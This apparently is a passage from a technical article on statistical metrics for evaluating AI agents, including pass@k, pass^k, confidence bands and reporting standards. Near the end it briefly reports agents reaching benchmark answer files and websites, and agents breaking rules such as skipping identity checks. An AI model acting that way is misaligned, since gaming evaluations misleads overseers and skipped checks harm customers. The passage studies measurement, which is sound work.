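Milletarì and Kundu report an improvement of 3.9 points with a standard error of 0.8, a ratio of almost five. However, the last two terms alone would produce that standard error, so it appears to leave out the first. If so, it supports a claim about these 98 tasks but not about retail tasks in general. A rough check suggests that the improvement does extend beyond them. The success rate rose on 45 tasks and fell on 16, and a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand times if rises and falls were equally likely.

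The difference between the two versions is less certain at higher k. Across all five business areas, the 95% confidence intervals for the change in pass@5 and pass@20 both include zero. The trained version clearly leads on pass@1, but the results do not show which version leads on pass@20. They therefore do not establish a reversal.

When n = k, only tasks with different results for the two agents affect the comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash's lead over GPT-6 Astra on pass^8 in the audit tasks rests on two tasks, and two coin flips match half the time. The evidence for a reversal between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 on Thinkingbox is much stronger. Kimi-K3 solved 116 more tasks at least once, while Astra solved 163 more tasks every time. These leads would be more than nine and ten standard errors, respectively, even if the two agents' successes overlapped as little as their totals allow, which would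 make the differences least certain. Chance cannot explain this reversal, but a systematic problem, such as server errors during one agent's trials, could.

An evaluator who chooses two metrics in advance can test each difference separately and require both to be significant. Someone who instead calculates pass@k for every k from 1 to 20 and then looks for a change in order has more chances to mistake noise for a reversal. Estimates at neighboring values of k use the same trials, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. A correction for the extra comparisons that ignores this makes real reversals too hard to detect.

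### Testing a whole curve at once

*When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) provides a test for whether a reversal is real. The paper addresses a dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a program can check. The dispute is about mathematics models, not agents.

As Yang describes it, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models beat their original "base" models at k = 1 but fell behind by k = 256. They concluded that training only "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar explanation. Wen and colleagues (2026) blamed the metric and argued that training does improve the reasoning behind the answers. ProRL (2025), which introduced one of the trained models, argued that longer training on more varied problems does extend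 what a model can solve. Both sides assumed that the pass@k curves really crossed.

Yang's test has six steps:

1. For each problem, estimate pass@k for both models at every k, and subtract the base model's value from the trained model's.
2. Average these differences over problems to get the difference curve, D(k). Calculate its standard error at each k from the spread between problems.
3. Draw one random number for each problem from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiply the problem's deviation from the average by this number at every k, and average the results over problems. This produces one curve of simulated noise. Repeat 4,000 times.
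4. For each simulated curve, record its greatest distance from zero at any k, measured in standard errors. Find the value that 95% of these distances do not exceed.
5. Draw a band that extends this many standard errors above and below D(k).
6. Accept a crossing only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

The third step is called a multiplier bootstrap. Suppose one problem's difference is 0.30 above the average at k = 1 and 0.10 below it at k = 8. If its random number is 0.5, it adds 0.15 to the simulated noise at k = 1 and −0.05 at k = 8. If its number is −2, it adds −0.60 and 0.20. Using the same number at every k preserves the correlation between errors at different values of k. In Yang's simulations of one comparison, this test detected a loss 22% of the time, compared with 11% for a standard correction that ignores this correlation.

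The band is simultaneous, meaning that in about 95% of evaluations it contains the true difference at every k. For the trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B, the band was above zero for every k from 1 to 10 and below zero for every k from 61 to 128. This supports a crossing, with the trained model first falling behind between k = 11 and k = 61.

These steps also work for metrics other than pass@k. For example, an evaluator could build one band over the differences in pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 and look for both a positive and a negative difference among them. However, the method needs many tasks, so it would not be reliable for a comparison like the audit one, where only a handful of tasks separate the agents.

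### How many crossings pass the test

Yang first tested nine publicly available trained models on 1,000 problems, with answers limited to between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Six of the nine difference curves crossed zero, but only one, for a version of Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion. The upper edge of its band fell below zero from k = 114 onward, but by less than 0.1 percentage points. None met the criterion after a correction for testing several models.

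The other crossings may still be real despite these results. The evaluation of ProRL had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossing of the size Yang estimated. It would have needed 8,000 problems for an 80% chance of detecting even the loss at high k. As with pass@1, adding problems helps more than adding trials per problem. At a stricter significance level, about a million answers gave an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss when spread over 4,000 problems, but only a 49% chance when concentrated on 1,000.

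Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,000 tokens per answer. Each model attempted each problem 128 times.

| Trained model | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossing supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
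| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The ranking of the two smaller models relative to their base model really did reverse, but neither of the larger models showed a statistically significant loss.

A small group of problems accounts for the losses. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once, and they solved only 12 and 11 problems, respectively, that the base model never had. The results support neither side fully, because training also improved performance on most of the hard problems. For example, the base model solved two problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, and ProRL then solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On the problems it no longer solved, a trained model usually kept giving the same wrong answer.

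The training method may also matter. Yang trained five versions of one small model and tested them on 3,000 new problems up to k = 4,096. Four versions used reinforcement learning, and all fell behind the base model at around k = 200. The fifth learned from worked solutions and stayed ahead throughout. The evidence against reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks from the curves, because only one of the four crossings met the two-sign criterion and the bands for all four included zero at k = 4,096.

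### Token limits can create or hide a crossing

The amount that a model may write can decide the result of the test. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits:

| Limit per answer | Answers cut off: base model | Answers cut off: DeepScaleR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | no crossing |
| 16,000 tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | the curves cross, but the test does not support it |
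| 32,000 tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | supported crossing |

An answer that reaches the token limit before giving a result counts as wrong. The base model tends to write more, so a tight limit lowers its scores more and keeps it from overtaking the trained model. A tight limit can also hurt trained models more. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, the trained models lost more answers than the base model and fell behind it at every k. With 8,000 tokens, they led on pass@1, and the data did not support any loss to the base model.

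Limits on turns, time or tool calls could affect agents in the same way. But Yang did not test agents that use tools over several turns, so it is unknown how many crossings between agents would pass the test.

### Why a few trials cannot predict many

Twenty trials per task are usually not enough to determine how an agent would do in 100, even if the benchmark has an unlimited number of tasks.

Take two invented agents, R and S. R has no chance on a quarter of tasks and succeeds with probability 2/3 on the rest. S always solves a quarter of tasks and succeeds with probability 1/3 on the rest. If an evaluator runs two trials per task, both agents will succeed zero times on a third of tasks, once on another third and twice on the remaining third. Yet their scores at higher k are very different:

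| Agent | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass^2 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| S | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

More tasks would only confirm the three equal shares more precisely. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that this limit is general. The numbers of successes in n trials determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, but not of higher powers. Pass@k depends on powers up to p^k, so for every k above n, two sets of tasks can give the same results in n trials but different values of pass@k.

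Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to examine what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem, but an unlimited number of such problems, could conclude about the failure rate at k = 1,000. In four combinations of model and dataset, the highest failure rate consistent with the 16-attempt results was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest.

The range can also almost vanish, as it did with 64 attempts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the model had a success rate above 20% on every problem but one. Whether an extrapolation is safe depends on how the small values of p are spread, which a few trials measure badly. In Yang's example, a problem with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.00001 will each most likely show no successes in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, the first has a 98% chance of at least one success and the second a 4% chance.

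Researchers often extrapolate pass@k by fitting a curve to the measured values and extending it to larger k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the most common method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. An ordinary fit treats the pass@k estimates as independent and equally precise, but they share trials and differ in precision. The true curve may also straighten only at values of k well above those measured.

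Another approach is to assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For agents R and S, the best fit would make every value of p equally likely, giving both agents a pass@10 of 0.91, which is too high for R and too low for S. On GSM8K, Singh and Singh found that a forecast of this kind understated the failure rate by a factor of at least 85.

Singh and Singh show that, however p varies, the failure rate at k lies between the failure rate at n raised to the power k/n and the failure rate at n itself. The same argument works for pass^k. Claude Opus 5 had a pass^20 of 47.5% on Thinkingbox, so, ignoring the error in that estimate, its pass^100 lies between 2.4% and 47.5%. That range is too wide to be much use to a company that needs 100 successes in a row.

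### Bayesian rankings and their assumptions

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri et al.) recommends a Bayesian estimate of p, the agent's chance of success on a trial, which combines the results with a starting assumption called a prior. The paper uses a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely before the first trial. After c successes in n trials, the estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). An agent that succeeds in all eight of its trials gets an estimate of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09, whereas its raw success rate would be 1.00 with an estimated error of zero.

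Averaging these estimates over tasks gives an overall estimate for each agent, with a credible interval, a range that contains the true average with a stated probability if the assumptions hold. The gap between two agents, divided by their combined standard deviation, determines the probability that their order is right. In a simulation with 30 questions and two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%, it took about 199 trials per question for this probability to reach 95%. With 80 trials, the estimated order was right 84% of the time.

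The abstract's simpler rule is to call a difference meaningful only if the two intervals do not overlap. This is stricter than the calculation, because it requires a gap about 1.4 times as large when the intervals are equally wide.

When every agent has the same number of trials, the Bayesian estimate gives the same ranking as pass@1. It adds a measure of uncertainty but does not resolve any disagreement between pass@1 and pass^k. When the numbers of trials differ, the Bayesian and pass@1 rankings can differ too. An agent with no successes in three trials gets an estimate of 0.20, higher than the 0.17 for an agent with one success in ten.

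Hariri and colleagues also found that pass@k rankings took longer than the Bayesian ranking to match the ranking by mean accuracy over all 80 trials. On one contest, the Bayesian ranking needed about 44 trials on average and the best pass@k ranking about 70. Pass@k doesn't measure mean accuracy, so part of this delay may be real disagreement and not noise. In a later paper on ranking methods, they acknowledge that different methods need not approach the same order, however many trials an evaluator runs.

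The credible intervals treat the tasks as fixed, and their width shrinks toward zero as trials increase, so they support claims only about the benchmark. They also assume that trials are independent.

The prior matters much more for pass@k and pass^k than for the mean. Scorio, the software library that Hariri and colleagues released, calculates both with a uniform prior by default. For a task with no successes in eight trials, this prior gives an estimated pass@8 of 0.47. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed every trial on 25 of the audit tasks, so those tasks alone would add the equivalent of almost 12 solved tasks to its pass@8 score.

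An evaluator can instead estimate the prior from the results on all the tasks. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, does this for coding tasks with few samples each. If an agent fails many tasks on every trial, this prior gives more weight to very low values of p, and the estimate for each of those tasks falls. Each task's estimate then depends on the other tasks in the benchmark, so a task unlike the rest can get a worse estimate than its own trials alone would give.

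## Which metric answers which question, and what to report

When two agents really do rank in opposite orders on two metrics, which one is better depends on how someone will use the agent, so more trials cannot resolve the disagreement.

| Use | Metric | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| One unattended attempt at each task | pass@1 | the benchmark's mix of tasks resembles the user's |
| Several attempts, with a checker that recognizes success | pass@k, minus the cost of retries and checker errors | a failed attempt does no harm |
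| The same job many times, where one failure spoils the series | pass^k | k matches the length of the series |
| Partial work that a person will finish | mean progress | each subgoal achieved saves that person work |
| A search that the user may stop at any moment | AUC | the horizon matches the user's patience |
| Finding out whether an agent can ever do something dangerous | pass@k with a large k | a low score is only weak reassurance |

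Whether a given pass@1 is high enough depends on what a failure costs. If a success saves $5 and a failure costs $45 to fix, an agent is worth using only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If a person reviews every result and a failure wastes only $5 of their time, anything above 50% is enough. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also distinguish automation from assistance, arguing that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable on its own.

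Mean progress overstates an agent's value if finding the missing part takes as long as doing the whole task. AUC is a poor choice for a fixed deadline, because it gives a higher score to earlier progress even when the result at the deadline is the same. The share of trials that succeed before the deadline is simpler and more relevant.

### The dispute over pass@k

Brooker, an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that pass@k can make almost anything look good. If success means rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die, pass@25 is 72% and pass@100 is 99.4%, although each roll succeeds only 5% of the time. Brooker points out that someone whose agent succeeds once in ten tries is not happy with it. People also give agents jobs with several steps and are satisfied only when every step works, a standard closer to pass^k.

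Brooker allows an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no people in the loop, and the arithmetic supports it. If a system stops at the first success and never makes more than k attempts, it makes [1 − (1 − p)^k]/p attempts on average. Dividing by its chance of success leaves 1/p, so the die needs an average of 20 rolls per success, whatever k is. If a roll costs one cent and a success is worth a dollar, each success costs 20 cents on average, well below its value.

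The calculation is less favorable over a whole benchmark, because the agent uses every allowed attempt on tasks it cannot solve. With up to five attempts per task, an agent with p = 0.5 on every task solves 97% of them and averages 1.9 attempts per task. An agent that always solves 55% of tasks and never solves the others still solves 55%, but averages 2.8 attempts per task.

Each retry also needs to start from the original state. A programmer can discard code that fails its tests, but an agent that cancels the wrong booking has changed the state in which its second attempt begins.

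Clarifying an agent's instructions sometimes helps more than letting it retry. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of single attempts. Its success rate rose to 68.1% when the instructions were rewritten to spell out what the grader wanted. It rose to 64.5% when the agent was instead allowed up to five retries and told only that the previous attempt had failed. For Kimi 2.5, retries helped more, with a success rate of 62.3% against 55.5% for rewritten instructions.

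### When the checker makes mistakes

Pass@k assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when it does by having each model write at least 200 programs for every problem in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted. More attempts don't change that share, so some weak models could never match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

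Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this limit. Let t be the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system makes k independent attempts and submits a random accepted answer, that answer exists and is right with probability:

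- (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k]

The part in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts anything. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted answers that are right, and no number of attempts can take the system above it. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1:

| p | Attempts | pass@k | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 30% | 27% | 7% |
| 0.30 | 5 | 83% | 69% | 18% |
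| 0.30 | 20 | 100% | 79% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 23% | 17% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 64% | 31% | 65% |

On the harder task, pass@20 is 64%, but the system submits a wrong answer about twice as often as a right one.

Too many attempts can therefore lower the net reward. Stroebl and colleagues scored a right program as +1, a wrong one as a penalty and no program as zero. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free, and it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one. This is because easy tasks tend to finish early, which leaves the later attempts to the hard ones. Suppose half of the tasks have p = 0.30 and half have p = 0.05, with the checker above, and the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. The average net reward peaks at 0.16 with six attempts and falls to 0.12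 with twenty.

Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests than a weaker model's. But a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs, so wrong programs can still make up a smaller share of those that pass. For checkers that give a score, the effect depended on where the evaluator set the passing score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B had a right answer among its samples for 98% of problems, but the accuracy of its most common answer stayed near 43%.

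Asking more judges may not help, since they tend to make the same mistakes. On a smaller set from MATH, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it increases the rate of wrong acceptances (f) by a larger factor than the rate of right ones (t). For example, a vote that raises t from 0.8 to 0.9 but f from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the ceiling. Real judges met this condition on the MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) cites evidence that verification gets stronger as the solver and the verifier become less alike, which is a reason to choose a judge from a different model family than the solver's.

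Agents have the same difficulty choosing among their own attempts. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. More attempts raised pass@k, but the accuracy of the answers the agents chose lagged behind. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) shows how small the differences in a verifier's scores can be. On 36 Terminal-Bench tasks with both successful and failed runs, the median gap was only 0.049, and on 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02.

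### The dispute over pass^k

Pass^k resembles the classical engineering definition of reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues give as the probability of working without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. For pass^k, the period is the k trials. But critics have raised fair objections to pass^k too.

Pass^k mixes ability with consistency, so a weak but consistent agent can score almost the same as a strong one that occasionally fails. An agent that always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 0.40, while an agent that succeeds with probability 0.9 per run on every task scores 0.43.

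Because pass^k falls as k rises, a large k can make a good agent look bad. A large k can also make a bad agent look good on pass@k. With p = 0.99 on every task, pass^8 is 0.92 and pass^100 is 0.37. It is best to choose k based on how the agent will be used. If an agent runs the same job every night and someone reviews the results once a week, k should be 7.

Pass@1 is enough for many users. If every failure does the same harm and the harm adds up, the expected harm from k runs is k(1 − p) times the harm from one failure, where p is pass@1. Pass^k matters when a single failure ruins the whole series of runs, or when people need to know which jobs they can stop checking.

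*AgentWorld* interprets pass^8 as the chance of satisfying eight users in a row, but this holds only if all eight bring the same task. If each brings a randomly chosen task, the chance is pass@1 to the power of 8, which can be far lower. Claude Opus 5 had a pass^20 of 47.5% on Thinkingbox, but its pass@1 was 66.5%, so it would satisfy twenty users with randomly chosen tasks only about 0.03% of the time.

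Failures in use are not independent either, because an outage can affect many runs at once. When failures cluster, more series have none, but the clusters may overwhelm the staff who deal with them. A series with one failure counts the same under pass^k as a series with eight.

### Looking for dangerous abilities

Pass@k with a large k is a good choice for testing whether an agent can ever do something dangerous, such as break into a protected server, because one genuine success shows that it can, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

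A score of zero is much less informative. After 100 trials without a success, p could still be as high as 3%. If p is 0.1%, 100 trials have a 90% chance of producing no successes, but 1,000 trials have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The score also applies only to the agent tested. Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training. A different harness could also raise p, as Devstral-2's results on SWE-bench showed.

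### Measuring consistency by itself

Rabanser and colleagues propose a score for whether an agent's trials agree, regardless of whether they succeed. Write p̂ for the observed success rate on a task. Then:

- outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all its trials have the same result and 0 if they split evenly. With five trials, one differing result gives 0.36 and two give 0.04. In the invented example at the beginning, Agent B's tasks all score 1, so its outcome consistency is 1.00, as it would be for an agent that failed every trial. Three of Agent A's tasks have a success rate of 0.50 and score 0, and the fourth has a success rate of 0.25 and scores 0.25, so its outcome consistency is 0.06.

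The number of trials affects this score. An agent with p = 0.5 on every task should score 0, but it averages 0.20 with five trials and 0.05 with twenty, because a few trials often agree by chance. The square also equals 1 − 4(p − p²), so true outcome consistency is 1 − 4 × (pass@1 − pass^2). Using the subset estimates of pass@1 and pass^2 in this formula removes the bias, though the result can fall slightly below zero.

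A correction of this kind caused an error in an early version of the metric. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, the original formula divided a variance adjusted for small samples by the largest variance possible at the task's success rate. Every task with mixed results got a negative score, which the code replaced with 0, so four successes in five scored the same as three in five. The team fixed the formula after four readers reported the mistake.

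Outcome consistency partly depends on ability. If an agent's pass@1 is m, its true outcome consistency is at least (2m − 1)². At a pass@1 of 5% or 95%, this minimum is 0.81, so very weak and very strong agents both look consistent.

Another candidate is the coefficient of variation, which Abichandani and colleagues apply to AUC and final progress. It divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero. On one τ²-bench task, training lowered an agent's mean progress from 0.375 to 0.125 and the standard deviation from 0.518 to 0.354. The coefficient rose from 1.4 to 2.8, which would suggest that the agent had become half as consistent. These figures match an agent that completed the task in three of eight trials before training and one of eight after. Outcome consistency would have risen from 0.06 to 0.56, because the agent failed more consistently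 after training.

The coefficient is undefined when the mean is zero. Abichandani and colleagues therefore keep only the tasks on which every model of a given size has a mean AUC above zero. Adding one weak model to the comparison could remove tasks and change the scores of all the others.

### What Princeton's evaluation found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out another 24 airline tasks that had known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

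They also wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing, and a language model checked whether the agent had broken rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. This produced twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups.

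The main finding is that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over 24 months. On Princeton's current leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third on reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, although reliability improved slightly on τ-bench.

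Comparing the two trends needs some care, because a composite score with little room to rise will look flat beside accuracy. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1, and most agents are already close to that cap.

Rabanser and colleagues also report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that weak agents are consistent because they usually fail. The outcome consistency scores fit this explanation. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, almost as high as the four most accurate agents, which score between 0.81 and 0.87. The lowest score, 0.55, is from an agent with 50.3% accuracy.

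The results come from one harness per benchmark, and another harness might have given different results. Temperature zero may also affect the results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that removing randomness from the model's sampling lowered pass^3 from 22% to 17% for one agent but raised it from 13% to 18% for another. The newest frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, came out too late to be included in the study.

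Princeton also had to repair its own harness, which let agents reach a file containing the GAIA answers, see the benchmark's name in file paths and visit websites that host copies of the answers. The team fixed all three problems before publishing the final results. Repeated trials would not have revealed them, because an agent that looks up the answers does so consistently.

### What identical trials cannot test

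Five identical trials measure how much an agent's results vary on the same prompt, but real requests differ in their wording. An agent could have a perfect pass^5 on one phrasing and fail on another. On Princeton's leaderboard, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two kept that much when the instructions were rephrased.

Small changes on the screen can also lower pass^3. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only cosmetic details of the desktop, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61% to 56%. The drop for GPT-5, from 45% to 42%, was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's score hardly changed.

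Some apparent inconsistency comes from the task instead of the agent. If a request has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that alternates between them will pass about half the time. The clarified instructions described above raised pass^3 for the GPT-5 agent from 45% to 58%. Users make vague requests, so an evaluator shouldn't remove them all, but it helps to know how much of the variation they cause.

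Pass/fail results also leave out how serious each failure is. One agent may put a file in the wrong folder and another may delete it, and both trials count as 0. A trial can also pass despite a violation, for example when an agent changes the right booking without checking who is asking.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for the worst. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of trials therefore scores 0.99, higher than the 0.975 for an agent with minor violations in 10% of trials. They keep safety out of the overall score because averages hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average. A count of violations at each level of severity is more useful.

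### What developers disclose

Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers report only pass@1 and rarely mention how many runs they used. Developers' documents have become more informative but still omit some information.

Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* states that scores are pass@1 unless otherwise specified, with default sampling settings, and that Google averages over "multiple trials" for smaller benchmarks. This gives k and the aggregation method but not the number of trials, and the standard error with thirty trials would be about a third of that with three. Most scores for other companies' models come from those companies.

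Anthropic specifies the number of trials behind its scores, at least for coding. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that the coding scores in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials at the highest reasoning effort, unless noted otherwise. Five trials per task are enough to calculate pass@5 and pass^5, so Anthropic could publish both without running more trials. From an average of 80% alone, a reader can only work out that pass^5 is between 33% and 80%.

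Settings and test versions need the same attention. Two days after release, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) to say that Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark at "high" effort, not "max". In September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card explaining that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, with results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who compares a later model with Astra needs to know which version each score comes from.

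Some evaluators already publish several metrics together. Raghavendra and colleagues report pass@3, pass@1 and pass^3 for every combination of model and harness on their coding tasks. The pass@3 score was typically two to three times the pass^3 score, a gap that pass@1 alone would not have shown.

### A reporting list, applied to one report

Suppose a company announces that its agent Harbor solves 94% of 50 hotel-booking tasks (pass@8), ahead of a rival called Pelican at 88%. The company adds only that a program graded the results. The table compares what the company reported with what a reader needs to know.

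| Item | What to report | Harbor's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | model version, harness, reasoning setting and dates of the trials | a product name |
| Per-task counts | successes and trials for every task | missing |
| n and k | how many trials the evaluator ran, how many the metric covers, and what counts as a trial | k only |
| Estimator | subset count, plug-in or Bayesian | missing |
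| Grader | code or model, passing score, known error rates, and the rule for crashes | "a program" |
| Horizon and limits | maximum turns, time, tokens and cost | missing |
| Metrics | pass@1 beside pass@k and pass^k | pass@8 only |
| Intervals | an interval for the difference, and whether it covers these tasks or similar ones | missing |
| Cost | per trial and per success | missing |
| Other conditions | rewording, tool faults, and violations by severity | missing |
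| Primary metric | the metric chosen before anyone saw the results, and why | missing |

The definition of a trial is worth stating because some authors count a program's tests as trials. In an example from *Beyond Pass@k*, the paper on code-writing agents, this mistake gives different scores to two agents that pass the same share of tests, only because one faced more tests.

An agent already in use may need a more detailed description. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose also recording the agent's tools, access rights and operating environment, because a change to any of these can invalidate earlier results. They also set minimum standards, and an agent that fails a safety standard gets no profile, however high its average.

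Now suppose the company releases its counts, with eight trials per task for both agents:

| Successes in 8 trials | Harbor: tasks | Pelican: tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 17 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 |

Anyone can then calculate the other metrics with the subset formulas:

| Metric | Harbor | Pelican |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 49.5% | 75.0% |
| pass@4 | 84% | 85% |
| pass@8 | 94% | 88% |
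| pass^4 | 19% | 63% |
| pass^8 | 12% | 60% |

Harbor leads only on pass@k, and only from k = 5. Its lead on pass@8 is three tasks. In the best case for Harbor, Pelican also failed every task that Harbor never solved, so the agents' pass@8 results differ on only those three tasks. If each were equally likely to favor either agent, all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time. Pelican's lead on pass@1 is 25.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 30 points for these 50 tasks.

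A hotel chain that lets the agent make bookings unsupervised should choose Pelican. The metric for that use is pass@1, and the chain should have named it as the primary metric before running the trials.

A buyer who can reliably check each booking and undo the wrong ones for free might still prefer Harbor. Suppose a trial costs $0.20 with Harbor and $0.50 with Pelican, and the buyer stops at the first success or after eight attempts. If each task's recorded trials are taken in random order, Harbor would need an average of 2.5 attempts per task and Pelican 2.1, so Harbor would cost about $0.50 per task and Pelican about $1.06.
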